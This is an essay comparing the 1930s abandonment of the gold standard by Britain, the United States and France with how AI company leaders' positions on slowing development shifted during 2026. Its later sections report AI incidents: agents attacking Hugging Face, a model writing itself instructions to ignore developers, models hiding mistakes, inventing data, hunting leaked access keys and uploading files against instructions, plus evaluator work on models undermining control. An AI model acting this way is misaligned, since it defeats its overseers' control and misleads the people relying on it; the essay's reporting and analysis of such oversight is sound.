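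### Anomalies, elections or an accident

The gold standard doctrine was close to what Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, calls a policy paradigm, a framework of ideas that determines policymakers' goals, the tools they consider, and even what they regard as a problem. Such a framework is hard to challenge because policymakers take most of it for granted.

Hall distinguishes changes in policy settings, tools and goals. Raising Bank rate from 4% to 5% changes a setting. Adding exchange controls to defend the same parity changes the tools. Deciding that jobs matter more than the parity changes the goal, and Hall argues that years of adjusting settings and tools need not lead to a change of goal. A paradigm weakens as anomalies accumulate that its supporters cannot explain. Supporters stretch the theory to cover these events, which makes it vaguer, and they gradually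 lose authority as the new policies they try fail. Rival camps rarely agree on which data would settle the matter, so politicians have to decide which experts to believe.

Hall based his theory on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, so applying it to the 1930s takes it beyond the period it was based on. Blyth (2013), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, objects that the theory combines two incompatible accounts of how people learn. In the first, which he calls Bayesian, people revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. In the second, they interpret the evidence through the paradigm they already hold, so the outcome depends more on persuasion and power.

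Eichengreen and Temin doubt that the leaders learned much. They argue that mass politics ended the gold standard mentality, but only after national policies had led the world into the Depression. Workers now had votes and unions, and would not accept endless deflation. In a passage that Morrison quotes, they write that recovery began when mass politics removed the old leaders from office.

Morrison thinks British officials left gold by mistake, saw that the disaster they had predicted did not follow, and only then changed their minds, while still in their jobs. He calls this an "unintended experiment".

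The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. If Hall is right, the doctrine should have lost its authority before policy changed. If Eichengreen and Temin are right, the leaders should have lost power first. If Morrison is right, policy should have changed first, and the same people should have changed their beliefs afterwards.

### Harvey's temporary suspension

On 18 September 1931 MacDonald decided to hold an election in October. Harvey, still running the Bank of England in Norman's absence, expected Labour to win. He knew Norman was on his way home and would want much higher interest rates, which Harvey thought would turn voters against gold. According to Morrison, Harvey decided that if Britain had to suspend the gold standard, it should do so briefly and while supporters of gold were in power. He expected the shock to make ministers postpone the election, so that they could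 repair the budget and return to gold before facing voters in a calmer year.

On Friday 18 September the Bank of England stopped holding the pound above the level at which traders could profit by shipping gold abroad. Investors assumed that its credits had run out, and it lost £18 million. On Saturday it lost another £10 million. Harrison, in New York, urged Harvey to "fight to the last minute". French lenders offered another £50 million, and American bankers asked for higher interest rates and emergency controls on moving money abroad. The Bank turned down the loan and the controls, and put off raising Bank rate to 6% until after the gold standard was suspended. Harvey cabled Norman: "Sorry we have to go off tomorrow and cannot wait to see you". Parliament passed the law suspending the gold standard on Monday 21 September, and *The Times* reported that the suspension would last six months.

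Most historians, including Eichengreen, think Britain had no choice but to leave gold. The French loan would have lasted less than three days at Friday's rate of loss and five at Saturday's. Morrison's view that the Bank could have held on is therefore right only if the run had already peaked, as Harrison believed, and higher interest rates would have brought investors back. On either view, the men who took Britain off gold still believed in the gold standard.

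Eichengreen and Temin point to public resistance, including demonstrations and what newspapers called a mutiny by sailors protesting pay cuts. Morrison finds this unconvincing. There were few strikes, and the navy settled the worst cases at little cost to the budget. The Conservatives dominated the government by then, so this was not a case of a left-wing government giving in to its voters.

The election also fits poorly with the mass-politics account. The Conservatives promised a stable currency and won 470 seats, while Labour, which refused to promise a return to the old parity, lost 215 of its 267. Government candidates showed voters German banknotes from the hyperinflation as a warning of what Labour would bring. But the result is weaker evidence of support for gold than the seat counts suggest. Labour still won about three votes in ten, and the pound had been off gold for five weeks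 by polling day, so nobody was asking voters to accept more deflation to keep the pound on gold.

Voters did influence the exit indirectly. Harvey acted because he feared an election that the supporters of gold then won by a landslide.

### Alive at the bottom

The pound fell 30% in the first week, from $4.86 to $3.40. It later touched $3.23, then settled between $3.40 and $3.80. It would have had to fall to about $1 for Snowden's prediction of halved living standards to come true. Treasury officials, who had expected a very great disaster, were pleasantly surprised that they could manage a floating currency. Norman later said, "We have fallen over the precipice . . . but we are alive at the bottom."

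Britain's departure from gold was far from a clean experiment. Prices were still falling in the countries on gold, and Britain had just cut its budget and raised interest rates, so inflation was unlikely anyway. A determined defender of gold could have said that the collapse was only delayed. But MacDonald had told Parliament that the pound would fall uncontrollably if Britain left gold, and the pound had stopped falling within months.

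High unemployment had never threatened the doctrine in the same way, because its supporters could call it a painful correction. They had no such explanation ready for a stable pound. Suppose an official was 90% sure of the doctrine, and thought that a pound off gold had a 5% chance of holding steady for six months if the doctrine was right and an 80% chance if it was wrong. If the pound did hold steady, the probability that the doctrine was right should have fallen to

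(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.36.

Officials changed their minds gradually, over about six months. In October Frederick Leith-Ross, who had been one of Keynes's firmest critics in the Treasury, asked him for advice. Keynes first wanted a new international monetary system. When foreign governments showed no interest, he proposed a currency bloc for the British Empire, with an adjustable link to gold and the aim of keeping prices stable at home. In December Norman still told the government that Britain should eventually return to gold, but only once it had a healthy trade balance and competitive prices, both of which he had sacrificed to maintain the parity before the suspension.

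By early 1932 Frederick Phillips, another Treasury official, was asking for "cheap money and plenty of it to stimulate industry". In April he persuaded Chamberlain, who was by then in charge of the Treasury, to create the Exchange Equalisation Account, a £150 million fund with which the Bank could buy and sell currencies. Officials who had feared six months earlier that the pound would collapse now wanted the fund "to keep down the pound", because a rising pound would have lowered British prices along with prices in the gold countries.

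The Bank cut its rate from 6% to 5% in February, to 3.5% in March and to 2% by July, where it stayed until August 1939. Chamberlain kept postponing the return to gold. A year later the Treasury reported that nearly every economic indicator pointed to a slow but steady recovery.

In less than a year Britain changed all three things Hall distinguishes: the level of Bank rate, the tools for managing the pound, and the goal of policy. He also seems right that authority matters, since the Treasury took the initiative from the Bank and Keynes's ideas gained influence. But he expects a paradigm to lose authority before policy changes fundamentally, and in Britain the doctrine still had enough authority to help win an election a month after the country left the gold standard.

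### A new president in Washington

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933 and left gold the following month. On 19 April he announced an embargo on gold exports and said he would support legislation to inflate the currency. The order, issued the next day, also stopped the Treasury and the banks from converting money into gold, according to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*. Crooked Timber's *definitely finally actually not mistakably off the gold standard* (2015) describes how historians still disagree about which day counts as the departure from gold.

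When Roosevelt took the United States off gold in April 1933, his budget director, Lewis Douglas, reportedly called the decision the end of Western civilization. By then Britain had been off gold for nineteen months.

The objections continued that autumn, when the government began buying gold at rising prices to push the dollar down further. *More Deserters*, a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, quotes James Warburg, a New York banker who had advised Roosevelt, complaining of "the disregard of the accumulated experience of centuries". He wanted an improved international gold standard instead. That November, the United Press Association's *Roosevelt's Policy* reported that an advisory council of bankers at the Federal Reserve had also asked for a return to gold. Other critics predicted a speculative boom followed by a disastrous depression, according to Federal Reserve History.

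Roosevelt did not persuade these people. According to Time, Oliver Sprague, the Treasury's monetary adviser, quit when the "dollar tinkering" began, and Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the Treasury, left without any public thanks. After Roosevelt replaced his predecessor's policy, the advisers who opposed the new one left and others took their places.

The United States is the best case for Eichengreen and Temin. Voters removed Herbert Hoover, who had defended gold, and his successor abandoned it within seven weeks of taking office. Pressure from Congress also mattered, since many members from farming states wanted higher prices to relieve indebted farmers. But the voters had not chosen between gold and devaluation, because the Democratic platform of 1932 had promised to preserve a sound currency "at all hazards".

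Roosevelt had not rejected gold in principle either. When reporters asked whether the United States still wanted to go back on the international gold standard, he answered "Absolutely", and said he hoped to get the whole world back on some form of it. In January 1934 he fixed the dollar to gold again, at $35 an ounce instead of $20.67, which reduced the dollar's gold value by 41%. The goal had changed much more than the theory, since Roosevelt wanted prices to rise and would not let the old parity prevent it.

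### Why the gold bloc did not learn from its neighbours

French leaders could watch how Britain fared after leaving gold in 1931, and the United States after 1933. At first they had little reason to envy either. *Scylla and Charybdis* (Wolf 2008) finds that France was under the least pressure to leave gold of the eight countries it studies. Gold kept flowing into France after Britain left the standard. French unemployment rose slowly and stayed well below the European average, and in 1934 bank deposits were still at 96% of their 1928 level. Industrial recovery had stopped in mid-1933, but anyone who judged the economy by its gold and its banks would have thought it sound.

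The French had also lived with a currency that was not tied to gold. By 1926 the franc had lost about 80% of its pre-war value, and the inflation of the previous two years had been traumatic. Returning to gold had ended that inflation. A French official might therefore have thought the British result had little bearing on France. Britain had always gone back to its old parity, so investors might trust the pound to float even though they would never trust the franc to do so.

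This makes a large difference to the earlier calculation. Suppose a French official was also 90% sure of the doctrine, but thought that Britain had a 60% chance of a stable currency even if the doctrine was right for France. After seeing the pound hold steady, he would still be 87% sure:

(0.90 × 0.60) ÷ (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.87.

The reasoning had some basis, because investors do trust some countries more than others. But it meant that almost no evidence could show what a French devaluation would do until France devalued.

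Officials could also admit that Britain was recovering and still deny that France should copy it. Many people saw the British devaluation as a way of taking trade from other countries, and the secrecy of the Exchange Equalisation Account made them more suspicious. They were partly right that it harmed other countries. Their view implied that the gold bloc was losing trade because other countries had broken the rules, and that those countries should return to gold. The output figures did not clearly contradict this in 1933, when French industry also had a good year.

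Belgium devalued first, in March 1935, days after Paul van Zeeland, an economist from its central bank, formed a new government.

The pressure on France became serious only at the end of 1935, when its reserves began to fall relative to its currency. In May 1936 the Popular Front, a coalition of left-wing parties, won an election on a programme that rejected further deflation, but it had not asked voters to support devaluation. Between April and July, reserves fell from about 80% of the currency in circulation to 65%, and depositors withdrew money from the banks. Léon Blum's new government still delayed devaluation, apparently because it wanted to arrange it with Britain and the United States first. In early September it announced 21 billion francs of rearmament. Money then left the country faster, and France devalued on 25 September.

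The French exit partly supports each account. Opinion had been shifting during 1935 as the economy failed to recover, which is roughly what Hall would expect. The election then replaced the leaders. But France was losing its gold when the final decision came, so the decision is weak evidence of what Blum's ministers would have done if free to choose.

### What predicted the date of exit

Statistical studies can compare more countries, though they measure when a country left and not what its leaders believed. Wolf followed Austria, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland and Sweden from January 1928 to December 1936. For every month, he estimated the chance that a country still on gold would leave. In one version of his model this is

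chance of leaving = e^z ÷ (1 + e^z),

where z is a score that combines the country's circumstances, each with its own weight. A score of −4 gives a chance of just under 2% that month, 0 gives 50%, and 4 gives 98%.

Countries tended to leave gold sooner if their prices had fallen further, if their banks were losing deposits, or if they were more democratic. Those with more independent central banks also left sooner, perhaps because the public trusted such banks to control inflation without gold. Countries stayed longer if they had large reserves, if they had returned to gold in the 1920s at a heavily devalued parity, or if they traded unusually heavily with France. In most versions of the model, they were also less likely to leave while their main trading partner was on gold. After accounting for falling prices, Wolf found no clear effect of unemployment or industrial production.

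One version of the model identified the exact month of exit for seven of the eight countries and missed France by two months. This close fit is limited evidence because the model used at least nine predictors to explain eight exits, five of them between July and September 1931. With so few cases, many differences between early and late leavers could look like causes. Wolf also counted exchange controls as an exit, so by his definition Germany left in July 1931, even though it kept its official parity.

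*The Stability of the Interwar Gold Exchange Standard* (Wandschneider, 2008) used a larger sample of 24 countries over the same years. Rich countries, international creditors and countries that had been through hyperinflation stayed on gold longer. Democracies left earlier, as did countries with high unemployment, banking crises or higher inflation, and those in the group that tied their currencies to the pound. An earlier version of the study, *The Stability of the Inter-war Gold Exchange Standard*, covered 1922 to 1938 and found that large reserves and trade with other gold countries also helped keep a country on gold.

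Both studies support Eichengreen and Temin's argument about democracy, but neither can show whether voters removed the leaders, frightened them into changing policy, or had little influence. Britain fits the pattern of democracies leaving the gold standard early, but its voters then gave a huge majority to the government that had tried to stay on it.

Poland shows what else can hide behind a late exit. It was the only debtor among Wolf's eight countries that joined the gold bloc, and its neighbour Czechoslovakia left more than four years earlier. Wolf used his model to ask when Poland would have left if it had resembled Czechoslovakia in two respects:

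| Assumption about Poland | Predicted exit |
| --- | --- |
| As it really was | April 1936 |
| As democratic as Czechoslovakia | July 1934 |
| Trading as little with France as Czechoslovakia did | December 1932 |
| Both changes | March 1932 |

These dates come from the same small sample, so they are only suggestive, but diplomatic records support the same conclusion. Józef Piłsudski's authoritarian government feared Germany and the Soviet Union, and wanted French loans to modernize its army. In August 1931 a Polish diplomat in Paris said it would be a "political sin" not to use Germany's banking collapse to replace German capital with French. Wolf (2007), a separate study of Poland, finds strong evidence for this security motive until about mid-1933. Poles also remembered two recent inflations, but no evidence about prices or output would have changed their government's security reasons for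 staying close to France.

### From accident to argument

Of the possible causes of the change in policymakers' minds, accidental exit from gold has the best evidence, though nearly all of it comes from Britain. The archives record what Norman, Chamberlain and the Treasury believed before and after September 1931, and their views changed too much and too quickly for new personnel to explain it. But an accidental exit taught people something only if it tested their predictions. Austria also lost control of its currency in 1931, but it kept the official parity and restricted who could buy foreign money. The currency fell on the black market anyway. Because Austrian officials had not allowed an open devaluation, they could not see what effect one would have had.

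Replacing leaders changed policy in more countries, including the United States, Belgium and France. There is good evidence that it worked, but most of the new leaders arrived with different priorities and had not necessarily learned anything from the old policy's failure. A change of government could also strengthen the doctrine, as it did in Britain in August 1931.

The example of other countries seems to have mattered less than one would hope. Twenty-five countries devalued after Britain did, but Denmark, Norway and Sweden left gold within days, before anyone could know how leaving would work out for Britain. They were probably following an important trading partner. Sweden, for instance, seems to have spent the next years mainly trying to keep its currency steady against the pound. In Wolf's data, the British and American exits had no significant effect on whether other countries left.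 That is a weak test, because five of his eight countries had left by the end of September 1931, and only France, Italy and Poland remained to learn from the results. Irwin notes that Spain and China, which were not on gold even before Britain left, stand out among the countries that largely escaped the Depression, but few central bankers in Paris or London would have taken either as a model.

Of the possible reasons policymakers changed their minds, argument alone has the least evidence behind it. It did matter a great deal in Britain after the country was forced off gold in 1931. The Treasury had Keynes's alternative available, and without it officials might well have spent the next few years trying to restore the parity, as they had after earlier suspensions. In France, Paul Reynaud, a conservative deputy, made the case for devaluation in June 1934, telling parliament that the gold bloc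 had become the most expensive group of countries in the world. France did not devalue until twenty-seven months later, when its reserves were draining away.

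## What changed at AI companies during 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 were unplanned, as Britain's exit from gold had been. By mid-September, several chief executives were publicly asking for AI to advance more slowly. The same people had run the companies in January, so a change of leaders cannot explain the shift. Their statements changed a great deal, more than their conduct did.

### From January to September

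In January Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but AI companies' positions began to change before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic called in early June for development to be slowed or suspended, and in late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns.

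On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which said that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", much as regulators' supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

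Altman agreed the same day and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI too. Elon Musk, whose company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. President Trump said the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen.

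### Six more incidents at OpenAI

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An unreleased model from the Astra family had written instructions to itself in its summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

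In the other three cases, models sent files and messages where they should not have. They uploaded data to public websites without asking the user, exchanged requests and answers across training samples that should have been separate, and shared a workbook online despite an instruction to use only local files.

OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag one, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promised to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will usually involve other organizations, will take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

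The oldest of the six incidents happened the previous October, so the public had waited about eleven months to hear of it. Twelve business days would be a large improvement. But the attack on Hugging Face had caused the most alarm, and a similar attack would probably go on the slower track, outside the new deadlines, because it would involve another organization.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak security controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. He added that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". He was talking about how fast to build models, which OpenAI's doctrine of release and repair had left open; the doctrine is mostly about when to release them.

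### What Amodei said had changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons for his September position. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

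His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had done little damage, but he thought a more capable group with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Readers can check that forecast between March and September 2027, although if no takeover happens, it could be because the precautions worked and not because he was wrong.

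Amodei had also come to think that a delay would be more useful than it would have been in 2023. He wrote that slowing down made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models gave researchers plenty to work on, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

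This argument is reasonable, but it does not address his January argument that rivals would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He now thought the danger was greater and saw more value in extra time, but his belief about rivals had hardly changed.

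| 2026 | Amodei on speed | Amodei on legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Slow down slightly, using a lead gained by denying China chips | Start with transparency |
| June | Democracies should share chips and deny them to adversaries | Compulsory tests, with power to block a model that fails |
| September | "We must slow the pace" | Require outside evaluators at every frontier company |
| November | A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Power to block internal training as well as release |

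His position on legislation changed the most. The June proposal would have done little about prototypes that companies never meant to release, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Because of what the summer's incidents had revealed, by November he wanted companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and an agency with the power to stop them.

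### Evidence, pressure and self-interest

New evidence explains fairly well what changed in Amodei's position. In January he had written that stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of danger. The independent inquiry at OpenAI, which he cited, came out 17 days before his September essay. The evidence for faster progress is harder to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

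Public pressure explains the timing better. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had caused what Berkowitz called "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that week. Pressure may also explain OpenAI's disclosures, since at least one of the incidents was eleven months old and nothing about it had changed in September. But OpenAI may have recognized some of the cases only when it searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face.

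The influence of staff opinion is easier to trace. Amodei took his essay's title and the term "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July letter, which he had signed and which his essay linked to. Many of his staff had already publicly taken the position he was adopting, so he was unlikely to face much resistance inside the company.

Critics suspected commercial motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position gains if its competitors have to slow down.

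The problem with this explanation is that it fits almost any response. If a slowdown protects the leader's lead and gives OpenAI time to catch up, self-interest can explain why both agreed. It also fits Huang's dissent, since Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race requires. A company accepting a large setback that its rivals did not share would be better evidence. Anthropic accepted a modest one in November, when it alone delayed its next training run.

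The stock market's response also bears on whether competition forces companies to keep going. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. According to Parekh, they had dipped below their issue price of $83 the week before and were now at $98.85. If investors believed that a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its position to competitors, the price should have fallen. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the same weekend and may have affected the price, and one morning's trading cannot show whether customers will leave.

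The investor David Sacks objected that companies had already been free to slow down. OpenAI showed in August, and Anthropic in November, that he was right about short delays. Amodei's proposals suggest he would go much further if his rivals had to follow. He wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. On its own, Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days. Amodei noted that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. Nobody has tested what a company would lose by stopping for six months.

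### What outside evaluators were allowed to see

Anthropic kept its promise on access within about five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, who were given company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive findings.

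In its November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said the missing details might help other developers move faster, which is the danger Ding's model describes. That may be a good reason to leave them out, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a set of pilot projects with four outside organizations:

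| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
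| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The details come from the evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

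Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met that pledge.

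The episode is a fair test of Anthropic's founding doctrine. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier starts a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because job candidates, customers and journalists ask about them. OpenAI's decision to copy Anthropic's promise the same day supports him, but two months later OpenAI had introduced a weaker version. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replied that Anthropic's example also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. He thinks better safety practices don't justify that when even Anthropic's standards are inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

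Outsiders will find it much harder to establish whether OpenAI has met its deadlines for reporting incidents. The six or 12 business days depend on how OpenAI's own teams classify a case, so readers can't tell from the published report alone whether it was late. OpenAI could solve this by including in every report the dates when an employee flagged the case and when the company classified it.

### Releases, delays and the measured pace

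OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about three months after saying it would slow Astra's development, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, described several delays that some headlines merged into one. Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November until at least January, to protect it better from theft and to improve alignment. It had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his account of the last two. Since Fable 5.2 came out in November, the pause on releases must have begun after that or not applied to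 that model.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the training delay. Parekh notes that Amodei called the voluntary measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

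None of this had visibly slowed progress by early December. METR estimated on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate is a poor test of the September promises, because companies had probably begun work on many of the models before anyone made them. It does give a scale for judging the delays. Over *t* days, with a doubling time of about 110 days, time horizons grow by a factor of

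2^(*t* ÷ 110).

That is about 1.09 over 14 days, about 1.3 over six weeks, and about 1.5 to 1.8 over 60 to 90 days. A company that made no progress for six weeks would therefore fall about 23% behind the trend (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77). Anthropic will fall behind by less, because it can keep improving its existing models while it waits and can still use older models for research during the 14 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the total delay would be

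6 × 14 = 84 days.

The same assumption makes Amodei's proposed law look much better. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, about the extra year or two that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, the law could achieve what he wants, but Anthropic's voluntary version could not. His proposal also lets an agency lengthen the wait.

Congress had passed no such law by early December. Amodei's five principles were only an outline, covering risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and thresholds beyond which companies could not train or deploy a model without better safeguards. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agreed on both points. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much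 stricter bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI, but it had not become law either.

Politics may change this in 2027. CyberScoop described a broad voter backlash against AI in the November midterms, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

### How the AI safety community responded

Most people in the AI safety community who publicly changed their views became more worried. In August, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had grown "far more alarmed" after learning that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models could exchange messages. He thought their greater alarm was right given their earlier beliefs about alignment and about companies' supervision of their models.

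Forecasts for powerful AI also moved earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported that all the forecasters involved expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Previously, the earliest of their forecasts had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. The incidents showed how models behaved and how badly companies supervised them, which is weak evidence about when AI will match the best researchers.

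The incidents had more effect on ideas about testing. Outside evaluators had usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Others had already made the general argument, as Apollo acknowledged, so the summer's incidents strengthened an existing view. Apollo also stood to benefit, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's record of what happened between May and July supports its argument.

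AI safety advocates changed their strategy most towards Anthropic. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

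By the end of the month people were arguing over SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), a proposal that a company halt its own development whatever its rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, answered him. Häggström supports SURA because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Someone who believes the rivals argument would reply that one company's halt might delay very little.

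Häggström's case shows how a person can respond to new information without changing a theory. In September he compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. His opinion of Anthropic had fallen, but he still believed that only stopping would help.

According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts drew the milder lesson from the summer that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. That view would support better security at least as much as a general halt. People who favour a halt could test their position by checking whether similar incidents continue at companies that have adopted those controls.

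### Closer to France than to Britain

France in 1935 and 1936 is probably the closest match among the countries that left gold. Opinion was already shifting, but the government put off devaluation, apparently to arrange it with Britain and the United States first. Amodei has accepted the case for slowing down and wants his competitors to be under the same law before he goes much further.

Hall's distinction between settings, tools and goals fits the sequence well. Anthropic changed a training date and the number of people working on safety, which are settings. Outside evaluators, disclosure deadlines and the waiting period are new tools. The goal is the same, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's "theory of change remains the same today".

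Leaders of the AI companies changed what they said before they changed their policies, and the policies changed less, whereas in Britain policy changed before beliefs did. The summer's incidents exposed dangers in the way companies were already working, much as unemployment exposed the harm of staying on gold. But the incidents provided no evidence about whether a company that stopped for a long time would lose to its rivals. The belief that it would lose has done the most to prevent a longer halt, and it remains almost untested.

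The French comparison is weakest on what finally forced a decision. Blum's government devalued when money was leaving the country and its reserves were shrinking. The AI companies face no similar loss of funds. Less than two weeks before it announced its delay, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record.

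## Where the comparison fails and what institutions could do

AI companies and governments face no drain on reserves that would force a decision, so they will have to judge for themselves when to change course. The history of the gold standard could mislead them, partly because they know how it ended. Anyone who searches the past for doctrines that blinded people will find ones that were wrong, because nobody calls a stubborn belief blinding when it turns out to be true.

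### When holding firm was right

In September 2011 physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory, 730 km away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists still believed that nothing travels faster than light. To an outsider, they looked much like Harvey explaining away the run on the pound, but his explanations never had to pass the kind of check that followed. The OPERA team kept searching for a fault and early in 2012 found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had thrown off the timing. Other experiments then measured the neutrinos' speed and found nothing unusual.

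*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) describes an example from gold's own history. Britain suspended convertibility in 1797, during a war with France, after a run on its banks. The war ended in 1815, but the Bank of England kept asking for more time before resuming it. In 1819 Parliament set a timetable for returning at the old parity. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers, who were being hurt by deflation, wanted a lower one. Parliament refused, and Britain returned to gold in 1821.

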